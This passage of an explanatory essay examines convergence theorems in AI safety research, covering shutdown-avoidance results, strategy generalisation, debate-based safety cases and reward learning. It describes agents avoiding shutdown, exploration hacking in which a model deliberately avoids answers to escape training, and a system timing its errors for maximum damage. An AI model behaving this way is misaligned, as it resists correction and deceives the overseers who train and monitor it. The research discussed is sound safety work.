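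The same idea applies to shutdown. Suppose an agent in a new situation can either shut down or carry on, and it has learned a goal drawn at random from the set compatible with its training. It receives the reward for the shutdown state only once, but it can repeatedly collect the reward for any state it can keep returning to. If shutting down is best under a compatible goal, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one such returnable state produces a goal under which the agent prefers to carry on. The new goal is also compatible, because the agent visited neither state in training. With n returnable states, each goal under which the agent prefers shutdown therefore corresponds to n different goals under which it prefers to carry on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown.

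With three returnable states, the bound is 75%. The true share can be much higher. Suppose γ = 0.9, the agent could stay in any of the three states forever, and all rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Staying in a state is worth ten times its reward, so shutdown is best only if the shutdown reward is more than ten times the largest of the others, which has a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening.

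The result depends heavily on its assumptions, most of which Krakovna and Kramar list. They assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that training picks it at random, that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are never negative, that the discount factor is high, and that no training state is reachable from the new situation. If rewards in the example ranged from −1 to 1, the chance that shutdown is best would rise from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 8, because shutting down can be better than continuing to receive negative rewards.

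The random draw is the most doubtful assumption. A softmax learner with a separate parameter for each state and action would not satisfy it, because it never updates the parameters for states it hasn't visited and so would act in a new state as it did before training. A neural network shares parameters across states, so training does affect how it acts in new ones, but which compatible goal it learns, if any, depends on its architecture, data and optimizer. The theorem is best read as a warning that good behavior in training is weak evidence about a choice that training never included. Developers can include shutdown in training, which removes many of the goals that oppose it, but they cannot include every situation.

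Cheng and colleagues give a more constructive answer. In their model, training changes how often each strategy is used on a new prompt, according to how much the prompt's features overlap with those of the training prompts. Suppose the starting model would use search on a new problem 60% of the time, algebra 30% and induction 10%, and that the related training problems support algebra and induction equally, and more than search. In the limit as the penalty goes to zero, training raises algebra to 75% and induction to 25%, and eliminates search. This makes success more likely if only induction works on the new problem, but leaves the model unable to solve it if only search works.

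Their experiments broadly agree with this. Training on the same 48,000 math problems moved a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many tasks outside math. But the theory takes the features and valid strategies as given, and explains these results after the fact. Nobody has yet used it to predict how a trained model will behave in a safety-relevant situation.

Premises 1 and 6 are also in tension. The 15 averages that Wang and colleagues use determine their network's outputs on only three training inputs. They prove that, for a broad class of such networks, any smooth summary that determines the output on every input must contain at least two thirds as many numbers as the network has parameters, or 480 for a network with 720 parameters. So a summary small enough to make the ODE manageable may leave out the information that determines the network's outputs on new inputs.

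### Where researchers stand

The UK AI Security Institute wants to use convergence results as one part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe to use. In its research agenda, the institute proposes asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process produces a system with some property, given enough training time, network capacity and good human data. It considers tests of current models too weak on their own, and full formal verification probably too hard.

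The main example is debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. A developer would have to defend four claims: that training taught the systems to play well, that the game rewards correct answers, that behavior stays similar in deployment, and that being correct most of the time is enough. A proof about the game's equilibria supports only the second claim. The first corresponds roughly to premises 4 and 5, the third to premise 6, and the fourth to premise 2.

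UK AISI acknowledges that in some debate games, a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument whose flaw would take an honest debater exponentially long to find. It also acknowledges that training might fail to converge because of exploration hacking, where a model deliberately avoids trying certain answers so that training cannot reinforce them. This could work because, as the ODE shows, policy gradient hardly changes the probability of an answer that the model almost never samples. The run would then look from outside as if it had converged.

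The guarantees would also allow a small error rate. At 0.1%, a system that gives a million answers gets 1,000 wrong. If the errors are random, most may be harmless, but a capable and ill-intentioned system could save them for when they do the most damage. Averaging over many outputs would limit the influence of any single one, though this doesn't suit every task.

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse calls for convergence results for an earlier step, learning the reward function from human choices or ratings. These results would show whether the learned reward would be good enough to optimize if the process ran forever and, if not, how much harm the remaining error could cause. Skalse argues that purely empirical methods cannot give adequate assurance for very powerful systems, but that explicit assumptions with quantitative bounds could. The agenda would help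 with premise 1, because a flawed reward produces a flawed mean field. Skalse concedes that it does not cover inner alignment, which is close to premise 6 and concerns whether a trained system pursues the goal its developers specified.

Sceptics have asked for a single convergence theorem that covers a commonly used algorithm on an interesting task. They point out that a robot that tried to visit every state infinitely often would soon destroy itself, and that a language model will never try most sequences of words during fine-tuning. An advanced system might also set its own step size to zero. Defenders reply that nobody would use these algorithms if the theorems failed badly in practice. The sceptics accept that training often produces agents that reliably reach the rewarded place, but they deny that this shows what the agents would pursue elsewhere.

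The point about visiting every state counts against theorems that guarantee an optimal policy, but not against the limit-set theorem, which doesn't require such visits. The limit-set theorem also applies to a system that can switch off its own learning, as long as the developer includes this ability in the equation. Every parameter value at which the system would do so then becomes another rest point. But the theorem guarantees much less than optimality, and it assumes that the parameters stay bounded and that the noise averages out ever more completely as training continues. Training with a fixed step size violates the noise condition, so the sceptics' request for a theorem that covers a system in use remains fair.
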